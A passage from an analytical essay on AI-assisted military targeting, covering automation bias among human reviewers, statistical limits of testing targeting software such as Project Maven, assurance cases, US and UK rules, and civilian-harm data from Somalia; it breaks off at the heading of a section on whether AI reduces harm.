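People also make fatal mistakes without AI, as the strikes in Belgrade and Kabul showed, and they sometimes reject correct output from a machine. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In Holbrook's experiments, people working alone were wrong 28 to 35 per cent of the time, so a good adviser could have helped them.

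Whether advice helps depends on when people follow it. Let h be the share of cases the person gets right alone, and a the share the software gets right, with independent errors and two possible answers. Suppose the person switches to the software's answer in a fraction r of disagreements, regardless of who is right. The person then loses h(1 − a)r of the cases by dropping right answers and gains (1 − h)ar by dropping wrong ones. The result simplifies to:

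Final accuracy = h + r(a − h)

This always lies between the person's accuracy and the software's. A reviewer who defers at random therefore cannot do better than the more accurate of the two. To beat both, the reviewer has to switch more often when the software is right than when it is wrong. The table compares the two kinds of reviewer, assuming each is right 72 per cent of the time alone:

| Software's accuracy | Switches in 58% of disagreements, whoever is right | Switches 90% of the time when the software is right, 10% when it is wrong |
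|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 81% |
| 72% | 72% | 88% |
| 90% | 82% | 94% |

Even random advice helps the reviewer in the last column, because each disagreement prompts another look at the evidence. But that reviewer needs evidence good enough to show which judgment is right, and enough time to use it. How often staff overrule the software doesn't show whether they have that evidence or time, since a reviewer could overrule it often and be wrong each time.

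### Remedies

The common proposal to have reviewers judge a target before they see the software's answer is not enough by itself. Participants in both the drone and aircraft experiments judged first, and many still abandoned correct answers. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite a study in which similar measures reduced overtrust in AI, but the task was planning healthy meals.

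Long use of the software may also weaken a reviewer's independence. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they no longer had it. A force could regularly have some analysts review targets without the software, and send any disagreement to a person who has seen neither answer.

Assigning someone to argue that the target is wrong would give that person a reason to look for the clinic. But this dissenter needs separate evidence. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), a study of drone teams in virtual reality, warns that flawed AI advice can cause several operators to make the same error and feel confident about it. Voting, or giving more weight to the most confident person, would not then correct the error. The dissenter also needs the power to put a target on hold, since the doubts one officer raised before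 the Belgrade bombing did not stop it.

Supervisors can measure how often reviewers miss errors by putting invented bad targets into their queue. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. The invented targets also make errors less rare, which may help reviewers stay alert if steady accuracy makes them complacent. After the Patriot incidents, the Defense Science Board made a related recommendation to train crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", as Hawley quotes it.

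Invented targets used to test reviewers must resemble real mistakes, such as an old barracks with a new wall, and the system must prevent anyone from approving one for a strike. A small number of them measures a reviewer's error rate only roughly, because someone who catches all 30 in a test could still be missing nearly one bad target in ten.

The evidence for showing reviewers the age of each source is indirect. Kahn and colleagues told participants in some rounds that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in others that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases with the well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent with the one still being tested. For the public, the rates were almost the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Trained reviewers might therefore respond to a warning such as "last confirmed in 2019". But the cadets were responding to a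 label that had no connection to whether the advice was right, and a recent date on an unconfirmed record could mislead reviewers in the same way.

Limiting the tempo of strikes gives reviewers more time. Horowitz and Kahn treat the link between time pressure and automation bias as well established, and the other remedies all take time that a rushed reviewer doesn't have. A force could set a minimum review time for planned targets and base its daily limit on it. If each review takes half an hour, 20 people working 12 hours each can check 480 targets a day, less than half the number US forces struck on the first day in Iran.

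## What testing before use can prove

A force that limits its strikes to what its reviewers can check still has to find out how often the software and the reviewers together get a target wrong. Before a war, it can do this only by testing the system on cases where someone already knows the right answer. If a detector correctly labels 3,000 desert photographs from one satellite, that is good evidence that it can label similar photographs from that satellite. It is weak evidence of how the detector will do on photographs of snow or from a drone, and no evidence of whether a building's record is current.

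The test also has to measure the right thing. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) points out that a module's technical scores may not match how well it works in operations. A detector may be scored on how many objects it boxes correctly in images, but a commander needs to know how many approved targets are wrong.

### How many conditions a test has to cover

A system's operating conditions are the circumstances in which a force intends to use it. For a targeting system, they include at least the seven in this table, where the number of values for each is an assumption:

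| Condition | Examples | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Desert, forest, coast | 6 |
| Season | Snow, bare ground | 4 |
| Sensor | Satellite, drone, infrared camera | 5 |
| Target type | Launcher, barracks, depot | 20 |
| Civilian density | Empty land, village, crowded city | 3 |
| Age of the data | An hour, a month, seven years | 4 |
| Enemy deception | None, camouflage, decoys | 3 |

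Multiplying these gives 86,400 combinations, so 3,000 test cases could cover at most 3.5 per cent of them. Some combinations will never occur, and a model may handle similar ones in the same way, but nobody knows in advance which ones it treats as similar. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, accepts that testers may need more data than they can feasibly collect.

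Combinatorial testing reduces the number of cases by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. With 20 target types and six regions, that takes at least 120 cases, and probably not many more. It efficiently finds faults that appear whenever two conditions meet, such as infrared and snow. But it can miss a fault that needs three conditions at once, and a single case for each pair can't show how often a fault occurs.

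Testers can also include the conditions they fear most. *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion piece by defence analyst Branko Ruzic in Small Wars Journal, proposes stress tests with allied and captured vehicles, degraded sensors, deliberate deception, and lost communications that leave the software working from stale data. These tests help find weaknesses, but their error rate will be higher than in ordinary use because testers chose difficult cases. Estimating the everyday error rate requires a separate sample that matches the expected mix of conditions.

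### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system gets a fraction p of cases wrong, and a tester runs n cases drawn at random from the conditions of use, each independent of the others. Every case has a 1 − p chance of being right, so:

P(no errors in n trials) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

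Upper limit on p ≈ 3/n

Showing that a system makes fewer than one error in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 13 errors among the 13,000 targets that a US official said forces struck in Iran in 38 days.

If any errors occur, the tester needs more trials to support the same claim:

| Errors in the test | Trials needed to claim fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
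|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

A system with a true error rate of one in 10,000, ten times better than the claim requires, still has a 26 per cent chance of failing a zero-failure test of 3,000 trials. Bad systems can also pass by luck, especially if a vendor submits several versions. If ten versions each have an error rate of one in 1,000, each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will. A buyer who sees only the passing run will be misled, which is a reason for someone other than the vendor to record every run.

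The limit also applies only to the average error rate over all the trials. If 60 of the 3,000 images show crowded towns, finding no errors in those 60 supports a claim that the error rate for towns is below 5 per cent, not below 0.1 per cent.

### Correlated trials, artificial images and wrong answers

The n in the formula counts independent trials, and most test sets have far fewer of those than they have images. If a detector mistakes a lorry for a launcher in one frame of a video, it will probably do so in the next. A common rule of thumb for the equivalent number of independent trials is:

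Effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of frames in each video and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same video. With 3,000 frames from 30 videos and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 59. A test with no errors would support an error rate of under 5 per cent instead of under 0.1 per cent.

A test that produces thousands of results may contain far fewer independent trials. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in an experiment called DASH 2, two vendors' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, but to only about 20 problems. If all 6,000 had been right and independent, the upper limit on the error rate would have been 0.05 per cent. If a program tends to get all its solutions to a problem right or all of them wrong, there were only about 20 trials, and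 the limit would have been about 14 per cent even with no errors. Some solutions were wrong, and many of the errors seem to have had a common cause. In one case, a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90, so one fault probably accounted for at least two-thirds of the invalid ones.

Artificial images create a different problem, because they support claims only about what the image generator can produce. Suppose a test uses 2,900 artificial images and 100 real ones. If the model gets every artificial image right but errs on 2 per cent of real ones, it still has a 13 per cent chance of a perfect score. The true error rate would then be 20 times the one the test seemed to support. A perfect score on the 100 real images alone supports only the claim that the error rate is under 3 per cent. The Pentagon's test office,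 DOT&E, acknowledges the same difficulty with combat simulations. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that testers need simulations because live testing in every combat scenario is not feasible, but that they must keep comparing the simulations' predictions with physical tests.

The test's answer key may also be wrong. If evaluators recognise only a fraction d of the system's real errors, the chance of recording none is (1 − dp)ⁿ, and the limit becomes:

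Upper limit on p ≈ 3/(dn)

When evaluators miss half the errors, 3,000 trials with no detected errors support a claim that the error rate is under two in 1,000. If evaluators take their answers from the same outdated records as the software, they will catch almost none of the errors those records cause (d is close to zero), and the test supports no useful claim about how often such errors occur. Running more trials of the same kind does not help. Batarseh, Freeman and Huang (2021) note in *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* that biases in data do not depend on sample size.

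Errors in the answer key can also make a correct system look bad. If 1 per cent of the answers in a 3,000-case test are wrong, a perfect system will appear to make about 30 mistakes. Evaluators will recheck those 30 and find that the system was right. But unless they also recheck a random sample of apparent successes, they will miss any cases where the system's mistake matched an error in the key.

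### Testing the error detector

An error detector is any check meant to flag wrong targets, such as a test for unfamiliar images or a comparison with public maps. Testers can measure its false alarms fairly easily, because most proposed targets are ordinary cases. It is harder to measure how many errors it catches, because that requires real errors to test it on.

The arithmetic for testing an error detector is the same as for testing the system itself. If a detector catches exactly 90 per cent of errors, its chance of catching all of n errors is 0.9ⁿ. That chance first falls below 5 per cent at n = 29, so a tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the detector catches at least 90 per cent needs 29 real errors with none missed. If the detector misses one, the tester needs 46 errors in total.

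When errors are rare, finding 29 of them takes a very large number of cases:

| Share of errors the detector must catch | Real errors needed, none missed | Cases needed at one error per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 14,000 |
| 90% | 29 | 29,000 |
| 95% | 59 | 59,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 299,000 |

Testers also have to establish the truth about all 29,000 cases, because investigating only the flagged ones would never reveal the errors the detector missed. At half an hour a case, that is 14,500 hours, or about seven years of work for one person. Improving the targeting system makes it harder to show that the detector works. If the system erred only once in 10,000 cases, the same test would take 290,000 cases.

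Running Maven's new checks on the database as it stood before the Minab strike would be worthwhile, but it would test them on only one error. If the checks caught it, that would show with 95 per cent confidence only that they catch more than 5 per cent of such errors. The result would prove even less if developers had built the checks with Minab in mind.

### Seeded errors

The practical alternative is to plant errors, as supervisors can do to test human reviewers. A tester could take 29 records that analysts have recently confirmed as civilian sites, change their classification to military in a sealed copy of the database, and mix them with 1,000 ordinary records. The tester knows which records were changed and has enough of them to measure the detector's catch rate in a few days.

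Software engineers use seeded errors to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a check finds 27 of 30 seeded errors, or 90 per cent, and also finds nine real ones. If real errors are as likely to be found as seeded ones, there were about ten in total, and one is left. If they are half as likely to be found, the check found 45 per cent of them, so there were about 20 and 11 are left.

Seeded errors are often easier to find than real ones. Someone who seeds an error by changing "clinic" to "barracks" may leave a recent edit date, a mismatched function code or an old photograph of an ambulance. A real stale record can be consistent in every field, because each entry was right when an analyst wrote it. People also tend to plant mistakes they have already thought of, and developers are most likely to have built the detector to catch those. For example, if half of real errors resemble the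 seeded ones, a detector that catches 98 per cent of seeded errors and of the real errors that resemble them, but 40 per cent of other real errors, will catch only 69 per cent of real errors overall.

Old mistakes are a better source of test errors. A force could take records it has since corrected and restore them to their earlier, uncorrected state, along with the imagery and web pages available at the time. These cases have the consistency of real errors, but they leave out every error that nobody has found. Analysts can look for those in a smaller audit by investigating a random sample of unflagged targets from scratch. They may find only a few, but even one that looks nothing like the seeded errors is a reason to distrust the score from the seeded test.

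### US test rules

The Pentagon's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) already takes some of these problems into account. It covers operational testing, which tries a system under realistic conditions with the people who will use it. The manual calls for an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data and that testers never give to the developers. The set should represent real operations, allow for faulty inputs, include examples unlike the training data and grow over time.

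Testers must examine the model together with the rest of the system and its users, and consider the consequences of the model's errors. The manual also warns that retraining a model on the same data can produce a different model. Kapusta and colleagues argue that a system's approval should depend on continued checks after changes to the software or its surroundings.

However, the manual applies mainly to models trained on labelled examples. It excludes generative AI until test procedures mature, so it could cover vision models like those in Maven but not the language models that write briefs and rank targets. The test office said in March 2026 that it would overhaul its policies and manuals.

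A separate Department of Defense guidebook, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), covers developmental testing, which engineers do while building a system. It calls for engineers to study calibrated trust (whether users rely on the software as much as its performance justifies) and behaviour that emerges only when parts work together. The Pentagon AI office's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability has released open-source software for testing vision models, including a toolkit that alters images to imitate blur, noise or a different sensor. Such tools make it easy to test many conditions, but the altered images are still artificial.

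There is little public test evidence on Maven. Inside Defense's *Key Issues Long-endurance sUSVs AFRL and AI Army drones* describes a January 2022 report by the Pentagon's inspector general, which examined whether officials had monitored Project Maven's contracts according to the rules, not how often the software was right. DOT&E's report for 2025 has no entry for Maven among its department-wide or Army programmes. To calculate a limit on Maven's error rate from the published accuracy figures, one would need to know the number of independent trials, the conditions sampled and the source of the right answers.

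### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025, the Air Force's DASH series compared battle plans drawn up by people and by software. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in DASH 2, AI produced plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but not all of the AI's plans would have worked. Major General Robert Claude said people would still have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. According to the Air Force's own account, the software was about as accurate as people after two weeks of development.

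The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in DASH 3, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 per cent of which were viable and tactically valid. The best AI system reached 97 per cent and was up to 90 per cent faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said the team saw no hallucinations. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

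These figures come from the organisers and compare the best machine with typical human performance. The top score among several systems usually reflects some luck as well as skill, so the winner may do worse in a repeat. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of independent plans. If there were 100, a score of 97 per cent would be compatible with a true rate of about 91 to 99 per cent, and finding no hallucinations would be compatible with a rate of up to 3 per cent.

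The human score is still low enough to matter. Software that helps staff avoid impossible plans could give them more time for other checks. But the plans covered factors such as risk, fuel, timing and routes. A plan can score well on all of these and still send an aircraft to a building that has become a school, so DASH 3 is not evidence that AI identifies targets better than people.

### The size and independence of the Pentagon's test office

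Somebody has to keep the independent test set away from developers and count the failed runs. In the Pentagon, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has much of the responsibility for overseeing this. The services run most tests, and DOT&E reviews whether they are adequate. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after weapons-testing scandals, and by law it is independent and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress.

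The office is now much smaller. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian staff to 30. It has since recovered a little, but sources give different figures for its original size. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives 126 authorised civilian positions before the cut. The unit-by-unit table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 in May 2025, 30 that June and 45 in January 2026. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) gives 94 employees before the cut. The latest figure of 45 is about half of the 89 in GAO's table, but just over a third of the 126 in Military Times.

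The office oversaw 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. But Military Times reports that, as of February 2026, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to the field. Staff told GAO that the armed services could use such routes to avoid tests the law requires. They also said they had to oversee programmes outside their expertise, and they lost access to a central store of test data for about two months.

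Hegseth said the reorganisation would save $300 million a year and make the forces more efficient. Former officials told Defense One that the change might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. GAO found a higher risk that weapons with undocumented shortcomings would reach troops, but no case of this happening.

DOT&E keeps its legal independence, and its annual report says it has remained objective. In practice, its independence also depends on staff, data and standing. The defence secretary, whose department buys the weapons, showed that he could cut the staff sharply. The cuts eliminated all but one of the office's senior executive posts. GAO has asked whether the director has enough authority over staffing to provide the oversight Congress expects.

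Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. On 30 July 2026, its director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine details into profiles of US weaknesses. That risk is plausible, particularly for reports that describe how to defeat a sensor. But a summary that gave only the number of trials, the broad conditions and the number of errors would reveal much less and still let outsiders check whether a claimed error rate follows from the test.

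Even a well-run test may not stop a flawed system. Ruzic writes in Small Wars Journal that programme managers can acknowledge a damaging finding, declare the risk acceptable and field the system anyway. He wants the specialists who try to make a system fail to have the power to block it. If they use a zero-failure test, they will sometimes block a good system, so the rules should set beforehand how many more trials a system must pass after an error.

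## What a full assurance case would have to show

A tester with the power to block a system still needs a way to decide whether the evidence as a whole is good enough. Even if a detector scores well in tests, a strike can still be unsafe because the target record is ten years old or the reviewer is too rushed to read a current one. An assurance case covers the detector, the records and the review in one structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use, with evidence for each claim.

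The argument starts with a top claim about the whole system. Kapusta and colleagues propose that, for any AI system, this claim should be that within its defined scope the system will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks ...". Nobody can test a claim that broad directly, so developers divide it into narrower subclaims and attach evidence to each.

They also have to look for doubts that could defeat each subclaim. Suppose the subclaim is that the army still uses the compound at the edge of town, and the evidence is a month-old photograph. A business listing may show a clinic at that address, so the subclaim may be false. The photograph may carry the wrong date, which would make the evidence unreliable. Even a genuine, recent photograph may show only a roof, which would look the same over a clinic. Safety engineers call such doubts defeaters. Someone has to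 answer each one with more evidence, narrow the claim until the doubt no longer applies, or record it as a risk that a named person accepts.

Without that search, people can write an assurance case for a system they have already decided is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft's safety case (an assurance case about safety) had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise because people generally believed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

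Small doubts can also add up. If the top claim rests on eight subclaims, each with a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false depends on how often they are false together. It is 5 per cent if all eight are always false together, 34 per cent if they are independent, and 40 per cent if no two are ever false together. Keeping it below 5 per cent in every case requires each subclaim to have a chance of being false of about 0.6 per cent or less.

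### A case for software that proposes fixed sites

Suppose a force wants software to propose fixed sites in one region, such as barracks and depots, as targets. Its top claim might be that, at up to 200 strikes a day, fewer than one approved strike in 1,000 hits a site that either is not a military objective or holds civilians nobody had counted. Both numbers are invented, and someone accountable would have to choose the real ones, because the framework by Kapusta and colleagues does not set an acceptable level of performance or risk. A low average error rate would not excuse a strike on a doubtful site, because the duty to verify applies to each target.

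The table sets out eight subclaims, the evidence each needs, and what is public about Maven.

| Subclaim | Evidence needed | Public for Maven |
|---|---|---|
| The use has limits | Approved site types, regions, sensors and daily number of strikes; logs of use outside them | General descriptions of its functions; no limits |
| Target records are of known age | Date someone last confirmed each site's use; audit of a random sample | Officials' accounts of outdated records; no audit |
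| Recognition holds in the stated conditions | Error rates by region, sensor and weather, from an independent test set | Scattered accuracy figures, many out of date |
| Checks detect errors at a stated rate and delay | Share of real and planted errors caught; time from error to hold | Descriptions of new checks; no results |
| Reviewers are effective at the planned tempo | Share of planted errors that working reviewers catch at full daily load | Some staff numbers; no error rates |
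| Someone can stop a strike | Timed drills for each weapon, from new information to cancellation | General facts about some weapons; no drill results |
| Corrections reach the source record | Time for a correction to reach the main database and every copy | Reports that Maven cannot correct the main databases itself |
| Testing follows each change | Record of versions, with new test results for each | Reports of changed models and added checks; no new test results |

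None of this public material is enough to support a single subclaim. The Pentagon may have better classified evidence, but because it has not disclosed its test results, outsiders cannot tell whether it has tested Maven well or hardly at all.

An assurance case would have to report how quickly analysts resolve flags as well as how many wrong targets the checks detect. Suppose the checks flag 90 per cent of wrong targets, but analysts resolve only 60 per cent of those flags before the planned strike. If unresolved targets stay on the list, the checks prevent only 54 per cent of the mistakes. Automatically holding every flagged target would raise that to 90 per cent, but it would also delay strikes on correct targets that were flagged by mistake.

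A force can test whether it can stop a strike by giving an analyst a made-up warning during an exercise and timing how long the warning takes to reach the crew. The slowest warnings matter more than the average. Warnings might take four minutes on average, with one in ten taking more than 12. If a missile flies for ten minutes and the analyst receives a warning at launch, it will reach the crew too late at least one time in ten.

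Corrections need a similar test. Suppose five headquarters keep copies of a target list, and each copy independently has a 10 per cent chance of missing a correction. There is then a 41 per cent chance that at least one copy still lists the clinic as a barracks. A tester could change a harmless field in the main record and see how long each copy takes to match it.

The last subclaim applies to more than new software. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies an unanticipated risk. They count retraining a model as a change. For this system, a new vision model would require reassessing the subclaims about recognition, error detection and reviewers. A new source of target records would require reassessing the subclaim about the records' age. Doubling the daily number of strikes would require reassessing the subclaims about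 reviewers and cancellation, even if the software stayed the same.

If one subclaim fails, the force may be able to narrow its use of the software instead of abandoning it. It could limit the software to site types with recently confirmed records, or have people propose the targets while the software searches for reasons not to strike. A narrower claim needs less evidence, but the force then has to use the software only as that claim allows.

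### What existing rules require

No current rule requires all of this for targeting software. The main rules were written for different things and tend not to cover intelligence databases.

| Rule | Decision-support software | Intelligence databases | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Only as part of a weapon system | No | Human judgment over force; testing; senior review of some autonomous weapons |
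| UK JSP 936 (2024) | Yes | Only as data that AI uses | Named responsibility, ethical risk assessment, and assurance throughout the system's life |
| Legal weapons reviews | Disputed | No | A decision on whether the law would forbid the weapon's use |
| Framework by Kapusta and colleagues (2025) | Yes | As part of the system they feed | A full assurance case, kept up to date |

The latest version of Directive 3000.09 dates from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Associated Press, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). Senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and deployment unless an exemption applies (Army Recognition, *US DoD updates Autonomy in Weapons System directive*).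 The revision added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits.

On 5 June 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, apparently with no public announcement of a new version. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should treat the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions instead.

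Widening the definition would not by itself bring Maven before the senior reviewers. The 2023 directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, so the department could argue that Maven is exempt because people choose from the targets it proposes. The review also concentrates on how a weapon behaves, and a weapon can work as designed but still be sent to the wrong target, such as a school.

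NSPM-11 covers national-security AI more broadly. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* reports that such AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and that agencies must test it for security and reliability. That wording applies to decision-support systems, but it sets no error rate to test against. Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that the memorandum also rescinded its 2024 predecessor and the accompanying guidance.

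JSP 936 is the British Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, published in November 2024. It applies to AI across defence, including software that proposes targets, even if that software controls no weapon. Under the policy, defence organisations should name a senior officer responsible for their use of AI and manage risks from design to disposal. Because the policy covers data, an assessor might ask how old the target records are. But as a policy on AI, it does not specify how often someone must confirm that a building recorded as a barracks is still used as one.

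Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must conduct a legal review to decide whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the article but reviews its weapons under its own rules. Lawyers disagree about whether the article covers software that only advises people. A narrow reading excludes it because it damages nothing, while a broader one includes it as part of the method by which a force attacks. Even under the broader reading, the review covers the system in general, and software can be lawful to use while one of its records is wrong.

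US targeting doctrine comes closest to covering the databases. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says the doctrine requires current target data and tells targeting officers to review intelligence from all sources rather than simply accept the code they inherit from a database. It also says that military lawyers take part in targeting at each level of command, but that a legal review based on the outdated classification would not have exposed the error at Minab. If a form wrongly lists a building as a "naval facility", a lawyer can apply the law correctly and still miss the error. An assurance case would therefore need evidence that staff follow the doctrine, such as the share of targets whose use somebody confirmed in the past month.

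Of the four, only the framework by Kapusta and colleagues calls for a complete assurance case. It covers both decision support and weapons, and it tries to join safety, security and legal reviews, which now happen separately, because a system can pass all three with a weakness that they all miss. But it is a non-binding proposal, written mostly by Pentagon staff. It leaves developers to seek guidance on who does what and which methods to use, so they could follow every step and still produce a weak case.

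A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably leave the same gap. States were deciding in November 2026 whether to begin negotiations at the United Nations. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays The Intercept's point that Maven would fall outside the treaty, because the UN definition covers only systems that both select and strike targets.

### Civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven

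Tests and rules matter less if there is good evidence of what happens when forces use the software. The most direct attempt so far is an analysis that Airwars and The Intercept published together on 18 November 2026. It compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when Maven's image recognition arrived at an airbase there. Bot Mutiny gives the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
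|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The last row counts injuries as well as deaths. The third is simply deaths divided by strikes.

Most of the rise in deaths corresponds to the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to the higher toll per strike. But one of Maven's aims was to find more targets faster, so the additional strikes could be an effect of the software if it led commanders to strike more often.

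The change per strike is also uncertain. The rate rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), an increase of roughly six percentage points. If each strike is independent, the margin of error is about 11 points, so chance alone could account for the rise.

A larger problem is that the rules changed at about the same time. In March 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, forces there needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those conditions, let lower-level commanders approve strikes, and used private contractors more. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, acknowledges that factors other than AI contributed.

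An invented example shows that the rules alone could explain the reported change. Suppose strikes harm civilians 10 per cent of the time under strict rules and 21 per cent under loose ones, with or without AI. The loose rules were in force for about a third of the earlier period. If a third of that period's strikes took place under them, just under 14 per cent would harm civilians, or about one in seven. In the later period, the share would be 21 per cent, or just over one in five. These shares match the reported ones, although AI has no effect in the example. But if loose rules alone would have raised the later share to 30 per cent, the reported figures would mean that AI had made strikes safer.

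Later events support the idea that rules matter a great deal. In January 2025, Hegseth removed the need for White House approval of strikes outside declared war zones. US forces then carried out 124 strikes in Somalia that year, nearly double the previous record of 63, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). Maven had reached Somalia seven years earlier, so its arrival can't explain the jump. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026), which counts 132 strikes in 2025, partly attributes the high number to US support for a ground offensive against the Islamic State.

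An investigation backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism supports the same conclusion. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that the investigation reviewed 884 air operations carried out in four countries between 2007 and May 2025, and linked civilian harm to the rules on who may authorise strikes and how much harm they may accept. But the investigation used Airwars's data, so it is not fully independent of the Somalia analysis.

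The Somalia figures therefore give no good estimate of AI's effect in either direction. They do weaken the claim that the technology had visibly protected civilians there, which is Shabibi's narrower point.

Repeating the comparison with today's software would be harder still. US Africa Command stopped giving casualty estimates in spring 2025, saying it was doing so "temporarily" while the new administration settled its policy. It had not resumed by 1 December 2026 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). Some of its announcements no longer say where a strike took place, which makes it difficult to match a strike to a report of civilian deaths.

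### What logs and incident reports would add

A full assurance case would have to show which strikes used AI, which Shabibi notes remains classified. For every proposed target, a useful log would record the software version, the date of each piece of evidence, the proposed label and rank, and any warning on the screen. It would also show who opened the record, how long they spent on it, and what they changed. Later entries would cover the approval, the strike, and what investigators found about the people there. Rejected targets need entries too, because a log of strikes alone would leave out the mistakes that reviewers caught.

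With such logs, analysts could compare strikes with and without AI under the same rules, against the same kind of target, in the same months. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from one in seven to one in five, they would need roughly 680 strikes with AI and 680 without. The whole Somalia comparison had 217. The Pentagon could get closer to the number needed by combining strikes from several theatres, which outsiders can't do.

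One case shows what could be settled with the logs. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, most US surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. His friends died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

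The software correctly detected a vehicle. A log would show whether it also labelled the vehicle as hostile, with what confidence, and what the commander knew about the people inside. If the screen displayed only "vehicle", the mistake lay in what people inferred from the detection. If it displayed "enemy vehicle", the label was part of the cause, and the developers should look for similar labels elsewhere.

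According to Just Security, the US Law of War Manual requires investigations of alleged violations, and a separate instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff makes reporting mandatory. A credible allegation is enough to trigger the duty. These rules cover possible breaches of law, but an assurance case also needs reports of near misses, such as when an analyst removes a school from a target list on the morning of a strike. Near misses are more common than mistaken strikes and can reveal the same faults. Combined with planted errors, they also help a force estimate how many wrong targets went undetected.

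The Pentagon already requires similar record-keeping for AI-assisted software development. Its September 2026 rules require teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rules also require a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. They cover how developers write software, but the same approach would work for recording how a targeting system reached a recommendation. The logs would need little storage. If each target's log took 100 megabytes, logs for the 13,000 targets that US forces reportedly struck in Iran would fit on a single two-terabyte disk.

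### The case that AI reduces harm

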